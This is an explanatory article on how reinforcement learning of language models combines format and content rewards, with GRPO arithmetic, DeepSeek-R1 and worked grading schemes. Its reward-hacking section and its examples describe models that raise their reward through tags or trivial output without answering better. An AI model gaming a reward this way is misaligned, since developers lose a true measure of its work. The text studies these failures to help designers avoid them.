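# Combining format and content rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

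## Format rewards, content rewards and how training uses them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a program or another model scores the response with a number called the reward, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already learned language from a large body of text, and they use it mainly for skills such as solving maths problems and writing code.

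Many reinforcement learning runs for language models score each response twice. The format score depends only on structure, such as whether the response uses the required tags, whether a block of data parses, or whether the final answer is in the right place. The content score depends on substance, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. The grader, which produces the content score, may be a simple rule, a test suite, a reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model acting as judge. Developers must then decide how to use both scores to train a single model. This choice matters because a model can earn the format score without earning the content score.

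### One training step

For each question, the training system samples several responses from the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Each sampled response, including any tool calls, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts.

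Scoring comes next. In DeepSeek's software, described in the supplement to that paper, one module runs the rule-based checks, using separate programs to execute code, match answers against a key and check format. Another module loads any neural reward models. The rule-based checks need no GPU memory, but they take long enough that DeepSeek runs them in parallel with the other work.

A raw reward means little by itself, since on an easy question every rollout may earn it. The algorithm therefore converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than the rollouts it is compared with. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimate the expected score with a second neural network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and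 takes the comparison from the group itself. For rollout i in a group of G:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the rollout's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four responses in a group receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

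The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 here and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

The rarer outcome in a group also gets an advantage of larger magnitude. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reasoning Curriculum (2025)* describes a run that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

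The last step changes the weights. For each rollout the algorithm takes the ratio of two probabilities: how likely the response is under the policy as it now stands, and how likely it was under the policy that produced it. GRPO then tries to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip limits how much one batch can change the policy. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of the successful rollout above by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain in the objective. The KL term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The system then samples new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the loop. Guo and colleagues ran it for 10,400 steps.

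The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in the usual case of one score per response, every token in the response receives the same advantage. So if a rollout scored on both format and content writes its tags correctly but gets the multiplication wrong, the update pushes the probabilities of both in the same direction. Training can separate the two only by comparing many rollouts, some with correct tags and wrong arithmetic and others with the reverse.

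### Why structure gets its own score

The simplest reason to require a format is that a rule-based maths grader compares a short string with an answer key, and a parser must first find that string in several pages of working. Guo and colleagues required the final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could verify it.

Software that uses a model's output also needs it in the right format, since a missing bracket can make a tool call useless even when its contents are sensible. Guo and colleagues listed structured output and tool use among their final model's weaknesses, and thought it would not be hard to build a reinforcement learning environment for both.

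Format rewards can also separate the reasoning from the answer, which helps the people, and sometimes the models, that read the response. Guo and colleagues rewarded tags around the reasoning because the tags make it easier to interpret and analyse. The separation also lets different graders read different parts. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while its safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalized responses whose answer section was much longer than their reasoning section, a rule that depends on the tags.

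A format score is easier to compute than a content score. The same few lines of code can check the response to any prompt, without an answer key or test suite. The model should also learn to satisfy a format check sooner, because one pattern of tags passes on every question and the prompt often spells that pattern out, whereas each new maths problem needs its own solution. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) bases its analysis on a similar imbalance, between a primary reward that requires successful reasoning and an auxiliary reward that the model can collect far more reliably. Its examples include rewards for short responses and fast programs, so it supports the point about tags only by analogy.

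A format score does not measure whether a response is correct, so a perfectly formatted wrong answer always passes the check.

### Four outcomes

For example, a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and must put its answer between opening and closing answer tags. The correct answer is 408. Any response falls into one of four classes, depending on whether it follows the format and whether its answer is correct.

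| Outcome | What the response contains | Format score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 398, without tags | 0 | 0 |
| Format only | 398, inside the answer tags | 1 | 0 |
| Content only | 408, without tags | 0 | 1, if the parser can find the number |
| Both | 408, inside the answer tags | 1 | 1 |

The condition in the third row matters because a strict parser returns nothing when the tags are missing, so the grader records a failure even if the answer is correct. The response then appears in the training data as "neither". "Content only" can appear in the logs only with a more forgiving parser, such as one that takes the last number in the text or searches for a boxed expression.

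Sarangi and Salam (2025) used the strict version in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward gave 0.1 for correct tags around the reasoning and the answer, and added 1 for a correct answer only if the tags were correct. A response therefore earned 1.1 if both were correct, 0.1 if only the tags were, and 0 if the tags were wrong, even when the answer was right. A model that solves the problem but forgets the tags gets the same reward as one that also forgets the tags but cannot solve the problem, so the two look the same on a reward curve.

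### How DeepSeek-R1 made the pair common

Much of the popularity of combining format and content rewards came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on two reasoning models that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without prior fine-tuning on worked examples. The model was prompted to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, according to the version of the report that Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* that September.

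*DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward with two parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and a format reward checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. The reward section in the first version of the paper gave no weights, but the journal version states that DeepSeek added the two rewards "with the same weight". Guo and colleagues also write in their introduction that the reward signal was based only on the correctness of final predictions. This is imprecise, since their methods section adds the format reward, but it conveys their intent to constrain the layout and leave the reasoning itself free.

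Even when the format and content checks have equal weight, training can favor format over content within a group, depending on how the parser treats a response without tags. If each check gives a reward of 1 and a group contains all four outcomes in the order of the table, a forgiving parser produces rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A strict parser reduces the third response's reward to 0, which changes the advantages to −0.90, +0.30, −0.90 and +1.51. The wrong answer with tags is now reinforced, while the right answer without tags is discouraged as strongly as the response that failed both checks.

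As Guo and colleagues describe them, DeepSeek's checks overlapped less than this. The format reward concerned the tags around the reasoning, while the maths check depended on the form of the final answer, such as whether it was in a box, so a response could in principle pass one check and fail the other.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found that they lead to reward hacking in large runs, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. R1-Zero's text was often hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and the tag check could not detect either problem. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on several thousand readable examples, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward slightly lowered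 performance in DeepSeek's tests, but the company kept it because people preferred the result. For general tasks such as writing, which have no answer key, it replaced the accuracy check with reward models and still added the format reward.

The design spread quickly. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential", and in October 2025 Zeng and colleagues wrote that training of this type "usually" pairs a format reward with an accuracy reward, as R1-Zero did. They use the same pair with different values. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and correct format adds 0.5, so a correctly formatted response scores 1.5 if its answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. Other projects, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, dropped the format reward.

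### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a trained system increases its reward in a way that does not serve the designers' goal. This can happen because the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. For example, in a boat-racing game that gave points for collecting power-ups, a trained agent learned to circle and collect them instead of finishing the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition, based on how two rewards rank policies. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns; for a language model, the average runs over prompts and over the responses that the model samples. Write J₁ for the average under one reward function and J₂ for the average under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

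J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. They illustrate this with a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the reward never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

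The multiplication example works the same way. Suppose policy A answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and uses the tags 60 per cent of the time, while policy B answers 50 per cent correctly and always uses the tags. If the parser accepts untagged answers and the two rewards have equal weights, A averages 1.30 and B averages 1.50. If the designer cares only about right answers, the combined reward ranks the worse policy higher, so the combined reward and the designer's true reward are a hackable pair.

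That verdict depends on what the designer cares about. If the answers go to a program that discards anything without tags, only responses that are both right and tagged have any value. Those make up 50 per cent of B's output and, if A's errors and its missing tags are unrelated, 42 per cent of A's. In that case B is the better policy, and the reward ranked the two correctly.

Hackability in this sense is very common. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. But a pair counts as hackable even if the rewards rank just two policies in opposite orders, and a training run may never move from one of those policies to the other. A hackable reward can therefore still train a good model.

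*Correlated Proxies (2024)* counts optimization for a proxy as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If the base model answered 40 per cent of questions correctly, policy B has not hacked the proxy by this standard, even though policy A would have been the better model.

A workable definition of reward hacking for someone reading a run's logs is that the measured reward rises while the intended quality falls or fails to improve. This is broader than the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which requires a strict decline. It includes a model whose accuracy stays at 50 per cent while its use of tags climbs from 60 to 100 per cent. With equal weights, the average reward rises by 0.40, but the model's arithmetic does not improve. The gain is useful if other software depends on the tags, but if they were there only to help a lenient grader find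 the answer a little more easily, the model has learned almost nothing useful.

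## Deciding whether to reward format, and writing the check

A format reward is only one way to get structured output, and it works best on models that already produce the structure some of the time. Developers can measure how often a model does so by sampling a few hundred responses and counting how many pass the planned check. If 95 per cent pass and rollouts pass independently, every rollout passes in about 66 per cent of groups of eight, and the format score has no effect on advantages in those groups. If only 2 per cent pass, about 85 per cent of groups contain no passing rollout, and the format score has no effect in those groups either. The reward has most of its effect between these extremes, where a typical group contains both passes and failures.

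### Other ways to get the structure

The alternative that takes the least compute is a clear prompt, which adds a few tokens to each request. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained base models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Its prompt described the tags for the reasoning and the answer, repeated that the answer had to go inside its tags, and ended with the opening reasoning tag. The base models often produced well-formed responses before any reinforcement learning. Weaker models may cope less well with long instructions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models and found that complex prompts often made training unstable for those that followed instructions poorly. It used simpler prompts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models.

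Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, can teach a structure that the model has never seen, but someone has to produce the examples, and the model may lose accuracy. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) taught three models to write an answer, a critique of it and, if necessary, a revision, each in its own tags. After fine-tuning alone, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 43.55 to 39.16 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 34.05 to 26.53 for the 3-billion-parameter version, but rose from 24.71 to 29.22 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning then raised all three above their starting scores, and they finished 0.7 to 2.6 points ahead of the same models trained with GRPO and no imposed structure.

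In *SimpleRL-Zoo* the loss of accuracy lasted longer. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started with higher accuracy than the base model but levelled off at a lower one, and 500 steps of fine-tuning did more harm than 100. Since the examples were short, the model may have learned to keep its reasoning brief as well as to follow the format, so the experiment is a warning about the choice of examples more than about teaching format.

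Constrained decoding blocks malformed output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the decoding software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to valid output under a given grammar to zero and rescales the rest. If the output must begin with an opening brace and the model gave the brace a probability of 0.02, the software raises this to 1. The result is valid unless the response reaches its length limit before the last bracket closes, but the values inside the brackets can still be wrong.

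This method needs care during training. If the training software ignores the constraint and uses the model's original probabilities, it treats the brace as the model's own choice. When a rollout with a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, the update makes the model less likely to write the brace, which every valid output needs. If the software accounts for the constraint, the brace has a probability of 1 before and after the update, so the model learns nothing about it and still depends on the decoder after training. In either case, a separate format score is useless because every completed rollout passes.

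A tolerant parser, which can find an answer outside its tags, suits tasks where only the grader needs the structure, but it will occasionally misread a response. If a response to the question about 17 × 24 ends with "so the product is 408, not 398", a parser that takes the last number in the text grades 398 instead of 408.

When the model acts through tools, the environment may enforce the format. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames from chosen moments. A malformed request caused an error that ended the attempt, so the model could not get the reward for a right answer. This approach needs no extra scoring code, but a request with one misplaced character gets the same reward as nonsense, so the model must be able to get some requests right before reinforcement learning starts. He, Qu and colleagues first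 fine-tuned theirs on 2,392 examples of correct syntax.

### Evidence against a routine format reward

*SimpleRL-Zoo* provides the most direct comparison of training with and without a format penalty. Zeng and colleagues trained two base models with GRPO on maths problems under two rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The other also gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not boxing the final answer. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later lost accuracy and wrote much shorter reasoning. The paper plots these results without giving figures, but it does report scores for the recipe without a format reward. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B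 rose from 10.6 to 22.0 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.3 to 55.2.

The penalty can favor boxed wrong answers over unboxed right ones, much as a strict parser does. Suppose a weak model produces eight rollouts: two right answers without boxes, two wrong answers in boxes, and four wrong answers without boxes. With a grader that can read unboxed answers, a correctness-only reward gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and every other rollout −0.58. If every unboxed response instead gets a total reward of −1, regardless of correctness, six rollouts get −1 and the two boxed wrong answers get 0. Each boxed wrong answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each right answer has −0.58.

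That explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, whose responses were mostly well formed at the start. The experiment also tested only one design, a penalty as large as the reward for a right answer. It is good evidence against strict penalties on models that do not yet follow the format, but it doesn't show what a small bonus would do.

Hu and colleagues went without a format reward at much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters with PPO, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The share of responses in the required format rose quickly early in training. The 32-billion-parameter model outscored DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model, built on the same base, on three benchmarks with a tenth as many training steps. This shows that a separate format reward is unnecessary. It doesn't show that leaving it out caused the gain, because the two runs also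 differed in algorithm and data.

That run still put pressure on format, because the grader used a strict parser that read only the text between the answer tags. Format and content were in effect one score. With tags in place of boxes, this rule gives 0 to all eight rollouts above. Those zeros do no damage, unlike the −1 penalty, but the model learns nothing from them. The rule relies on a starting model that already puts a fair number of right answers inside the tags, as Qwen2.5 did with that prompt.

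In tool use, a format reward can make it safer for the model not to call tools. The model in *FrameThinker* was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 that also reads images, and it had already been fine-tuned on correct syntax. When He and colleagues added a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model's tool use dropped sharply early in training. Their explanation is that answering at once, even with a guess, reliably earned the format reward, whereas every request for frames risked a format error and a reward of zero.

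The size of reward at which this happens follows from a little algebra. Let a right answer be worth 1 and correct format f. Suppose an immediate answer is always well formed and is right with probability g. An attempt that uses tools is well formed with probability q and, if well formed, is right with probability a; otherwise it earns nothing. The immediate answer then earns f + g on average, and the attempt with tools earns q(f + a). Using tools pays better only if

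f < (qa − g) / (1 − q).

With q = 0.6, a = 0.6 and g = 0.3, the limit is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15. Any larger format reward favors guessing, even though using tools yields more right answers (36% versus 30%). If the model makes fewer syntax errors and q reaches 0.95, the limit rises to 5.4. A format reward that is harmless late in training can therefore stop a model from ever practicing with its tools if the reward is present from the start.

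He et al. dropped the format reward because the environment already penalized malformed requests. They also tried a bonus for every tool call, regardless of outcome, but the model began repeating the same simple call and its reasoning degenerated into repetitive text. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was right prevented this collapse. The model still sometimes requested different frames from those its reasoning had just selected, an error that a syntax check would miss. They therefore added rules that compared each request with the reasoning before it and gave zero reward for a mismatch.

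Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in an appendix to *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* that they saw "no significant difference in performance" with or without format rewards, and left the rewards out for simplicity. Their experiments used Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They give no figures for this comparison and do not describe the format reward they tried, so this shows little more than that such a reward sometimes neither helps nor hurts.

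### A case where the format reward was needed

The best evidence on the other side comes from *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on 8,523 maths problems, drawing one of 13 prompt templates for each question. Some templates specified reasoning and answer tags, some a solution followed by a tagged check, and others free-form working. *PrAg-PO* added each template's own format reward to the accuracy reward, and both ranged from 0 to 1.

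They then removed the format rewards and kept the varied prompts, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Its accuracy stayed below that of the model with format rewards, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps, whereas the full method was still improving after 2,000. The full method's best checkpoint answered 51.8 per cent of the test questions correctly, against 48.4 per cent for ordinary GRPO with a single prompt. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of reasoning, which the format rewards only enforced. The result therefore supports using format rewards to make a model follow several formats, but it is weaker evidence on whether one fixed format helps the model reason.

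The disagreement with *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is smaller than it looks, because the two graders read different parts of the response. Hu and colleagues' grader needed the answer tags, so the model learned to write them from the accuracy reward alone. Lu and colleagues' grader needed only a boxed answer, so once the format rewards were removed, no reward depended on the other tags. A model trained with a correctness reward learns whatever structure the grader needs to find the answer, and there is no reason to expect it to learn any other.

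Developers can start without a separate format score if the grader already depends on the structure and the starting model produces it fairly often. A separate score makes sense when a reader or another program needs structure that the grader ignores, or when the model can produce the format but usually doesn't. Adding one doesn't necessarily ruin the run, since R1-Zero improved with format and content rewards weighted equally.

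How far this carries over to stronger models is uncertain. The experiments that compared training with and without a format reward used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and many were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A model that already follows instructions well should produce more rollouts that pass the format check from the start, so it should have less to learn from a format reward, and a strict one should be less dangerous.

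### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Developers who score format have to choose whether to give partial credit when the format is nearly correct. Han and colleagues used an all-or-nothing check with five conditions. The response had to contain the answer and critique tags, the critique had to end in T or F (for true or false), an F had to be followed by a revision, the answers had to be in boxes, and the tags had to come in order. The check scored each condition as 0 or 1 and multiplied the five scores, so failing any condition made the format score 0.

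An all-or-nothing check is easy to reason about, but it gives little training signal to a model that hasn't learned the format. If a model meets each of five conditions half the time, independently, it meets all five about 3 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain none that pass. If it meets each condition 90 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of rollouts pass and almost every group contains at least one. The check therefore suits models already fine-tuned on the structure, as Han and colleagues' were.

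Partial credit gives a model with a low pass rate something to improve on. For templates with four tags, Lu and colleagues gave 0.25 points for each tag that appeared exactly once. When the prompt already supplied the opening tag, they counted only the other three and gave a third of a point for each. A check that looks for all four tags in the model's own text would mark every response to such a prompt as incomplete.

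The risk of partial credit is that the parts add up to a good score for a bad response. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, used an unusually detailed scheme for school maths problems, and their paper gives enough of it to work through. It adds four scores:

- Correctness is worth 4.0 for the right number, 1.5 for a number within 10 per cent of it, and −0.5 if the software finds no answer.
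- Format is worth 1.5 if all four tags are present and well formed. Otherwise each opening tag earns 0.2 and each closing tag 0.3, and any duplicated tag brings the whole format score to −0.5.
- A complete pair of answer tags earns another 1.0, and an opening tag alone 0.3.
- The reasoning earns up to 1.0 according to how many calculation steps it contains, 0.1 if it shows no steps, and nothing if it is empty.

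The table applies this scheme to the question about 17 × 24, assuming that other wrong answers earn 0 for correctness and that an empty block still counts as well formed.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Answer tags | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, all tags, five steps | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| 398, all tags, five steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 408, no tags, no steps | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
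| 398, all tags, empty reasoning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 12, all tags, empty reasoning | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| All tags, nothing inside them | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A response with tags, no reasoning and a wildly wrong answer scores 2.5, a third of the maximum. A tidy response that gets the multiplication wrong scores 5.0, more than the 4.1 for a bare right answer. The designers may have intended this, since they say they wanted to encourage legible reasoning as well as right answers. But most of the margin comes from rewarding the answer tags twice and from a bonus for near misses, which makes little sense in exact arithmetic. Each component looks modest by itself, and the problem appears only when the scores of whole responses are added up.

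Chawla and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and their models did not get worse under this reward. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 83.1 to 84.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO, a change well within the margin of error. Their main experiments compare training algorithms under this same reward, so we can't tell from them whether a simpler reward would have worked better.

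### Duplicates, empty blocks and trailing text

Duplicate tags matter because, if the grader accepts a match in any answer block, the model can hedge by writing two blocks with different answers. Lu and colleagues withheld credit for the duplicated tag only, while Chawla and colleagues made the whole format score negative. The harsher rule can penalize a response that gives only one answer. Some models restate the instructions while reasoning ("the answer goes in the answer tags"), and if they write out the tag itself, a simple check will count it as a duplicate. One remedy is to count only the answer tags that appear after the reasoning ends.

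Counting alone doesn't check order. Lu and colleagues left order unchecked and found that their models learned it anyway, presumably because the prompt showed it and nothing rewarded any other order. Checking order takes one more line of code, so the main reason to omit the check is to keep the rule simple.

A check that only counts tags also passes a response with nothing between them. Requiring a minimum length of text in each block rules out empty blocks, but the model can still fill them with anything, so the grader has to judge whether the text is worth reading. Similarly, a critique consisting of the single letter T would satisfy all five of Han and colleagues' conditions. They covered this gap with a separate content reward for critiques that correctly judged the answer.

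Text after the answer is harder to legislate for. Base models often fail to stop, as Zeng and colleagues in *SimpleRL-Zoo* observed early in their runs, and may run on into irrelevant text, so a limit on trailing text is tempting. A tight limit catches good responses too. Suppose a rule allows 70 characters after the closing answer tag and a model adds this line:

"Checking: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408, as required."

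The line has 73 characters, so the response fails, and training discourages checking as well as rambling. If most right answers in a group come with such a line, the rule acts much like the −1 penalty that ruined Llama's training. A safer rule fails only responses that contain a second answer block after the first. Developers can also prevent trailing text by having the software stop generating at the closing tag, but then the model gets no practice stopping by itself.

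The check should ignore whitespace such as line breaks if no program that reads the output depends on it. Some of Lu and colleagues' checks counted a tag only if it had a line break beside it, as in the prompt. Every irrelevant condition like this makes outputs fail for reasons unrelated to what the developer wants.

### Checking JSON against a schema

Many applications need JSON, a text notation for data in named fields, instead of tags. A schema lists the fields and the type of value that each may hold. The check then has two levels: whether the text parses as JSON at all, and whether the parsed data fits the schema. Suppose the multiplication question requires an object with one whole-number field called "product":

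| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| {"product": 408 | No | No | No |
| {"product": "408"} | Yes | No, the value is text | No, if the grader requires a number |
| {"product": 398} | Yes | Yes | No |
| {"product": 408} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

JSON Schema, the usual standard for writing schemas, is permissive by default. A field is optional unless the author lists it as required, and the object may contain extra fields unless the author forbids them. A schema that describes the "product" field without requiring it therefore accepts an empty object. Text fields accept empty text and lists accept zero items unless the schema sets a minimum. If a developer reuses a schema written for another purpose, the shortest valid output may be `{}`, which is also the easiest for a model to learn.

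Python's standard JSON parser accepts an object that contains the same field twice and keeps the last value, so {"product": 398, "product": 408} passes as 408. Some models also wrap JSON in a code block or introduce it with a sentence. If this would crash the program that receives the output, the check should fail the response. If the program strips the extra text, penalizing it wastes training on a problem that does not exist.

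Partial credit works here too. For example, the check can give 0.2 for text that parses and divide the other 0.8 among the required fields, with each field earning its share only if its value has the right type. This suits long schemas, where one bad field in twenty would otherwise reduce the score to zero. But the right type is much easier to produce than the right value. A model extracting data from an invoice can get the full format score by putting a plausible number in every field, without using the invoice.

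If the finished product can use constrained decoding, that already guarantees most of what a schema reward checks, and training can concentrate on the values. A schema reward is more useful when the model will run without constrained decoding, or when a grammar handles the rules badly, such as a rule that a total must equal the sum of its items.

### Outputs to try before training

A format check is a small program that developers can test like any other. The cases below assume a check that requires one reasoning block followed by one answer block, each containing text. Running these cases through the complete reward, including the content score, also reveals unwanted totals like those in the partial-credit table.

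| Output | Format check should | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, 408 in the tags | Pass | The check looks for a tag that the prompt already supplied |
| Sound layout, 398 in the tags | Pass | The format score depends on correctness |
| The same response with different line breaks | Pass | The rule is stricter than any program that reads the output |
| Reasoning that mentions the answer tag by name | Pass | A simple count finds a duplicate |
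| Right answer followed by a one-line check | Pass | The limit on trailing text is too tight |
| All four tags with nothing, or only spaces, inside | Fail | The check counts tags and ignores what they contain |
| The placeholder "answer here" copied from the prompt | Fail | Any text counts as an answer |
| Two answer blocks, 408 and 398 | Fail | The model can hedge |
| Closing tags before opening tags | Fail | The check ignores order |
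| A response cut off in the middle of the reasoning | Fail | Partial credit rewards unfinished work too generously |
| For JSON, an empty object or a repeated field | Fail | The schema or the parser is too permissive |

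## Rules for combining the two scores

Standard GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so a developer with a format score F and a content score C must combine them into a single number. Each score is either 0 or 1 unless stated otherwise. A response that passes both checks should get the highest reward, and one that fails both should get no more than any other response. The rules differ in how they treat a wrong answer in the right format and a right answer in the wrong format.

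### Adding the scores

The additive reward is a weighted sum:

R = wF + (1 − w)C

With a format weight w of 0.1, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1, a right answer in the wrong format earns 0.9, and a right answer in the correct format earns 1. Correct format adds 0.1 whether or not the answer is right, so a model that can't yet solve a problem is still rewarded for formatting its attempt correctly.

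GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any score that is the same for the whole group. Lu and colleagues relied on this when they mixed prompts that required tags with prompts that didn't. For five of their 13 templates, they gave every response a format score of 1, which kept the rewards on a common scale without changing the advantages.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, used an additive reward with a harder format requirement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to read a word problem about a series of decisions, such as how much stock to produce in each period, and write a program that computes the best achievable cost or profit. The reward was 0.2 for a program that ran and returned a value of the right type, plus 0.8 if the value was correct. A program that crashes returns no number,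 so an answer in the wrong format cannot be correct.

They gave credit for code that runs because right answers are rare in this task, and a wrong program may still be partly correct. For example, it may use the right recurrence but have an indexing error. They kept the credit small because a model that gets too much of it may settle on programs that look plausible but solve the wrong problem.

Both extremes of the format weight do badly. With a weight of zero, the model would learn nothing from a group of rollouts with no right answer, even if some of the programs ran and others crashed. Before training, the model solved 9.1 per cent of the 132 problems in the benchmark. If the training problems were equally hard and rollouts were independent, 47 per cent of groups of eight would contain no right answer.

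Suppose that a serious attempt runs 70 per cent of the time and is right in half of those cases, while a trivial program always runs and is right 5 per cent of the time. If running has weight w and being right has weight 1 − w, the serious attempt earns 0.7w + 0.35(1 − w) on average and the trivial program earns w + 0.05(1 − w). At w = 0.2 the serious attempt earns more, 0.42 against 0.24. At w = 0.8 the trivial program earns more, 0.81 against 0.63. They earn the same at w = 0.5, but that value depends on the success rates invented for this example, so no single weight is right for every task.

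Worked examples still improved accuracy when the reward gave credit for code that runs. With this reward, GRPO alone raised accuracy from 9.1 to 23.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on worked solutions alone reached 34.1 per cent, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO reached 58.3 per cent.

### Making one score depend on the other

Under a format-first gate, the content score counts only if the response passes the format check. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train a 32-billion-parameter model on financial questions. A response missing the reasoning tags or the boxed answer got −2, whether or not its answer was right. A well-formed response got 2 if it was right and −1.5 if it was wrong. Correct formatting therefore raised a wrong answer's reward by only 0.5 points on a 4-point range.

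They also subtracted 0.5 from any response in which neither Chinese nor English made up 80 per cent of the tokens. This penalty equals the credit for format, so a well-formed wrong answer that mixed the two languages got −2, the same as a malformed response in one language.

Other parts of the training probably made the gate less important. The model had already learned structured reasoning from 291,000 examples, and the developers dropped questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. The credit for a well-formed wrong answer therefore had little chance to matter on the hardest questions. The experiments compare stages of training under one reward, so the final model's high scores don't show what the gate contributed.

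*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, used a much harsher version. The model was a grader that read two responses to a prompt, analysed them in two rounds and chose the better one. Malformed output received −100, a well-formed wrong choice −10 and a well-formed right choice 0. When the researchers removed the format check, the model skipped the analysis and wrote only its verdict, and its scores on three benchmarks fell.

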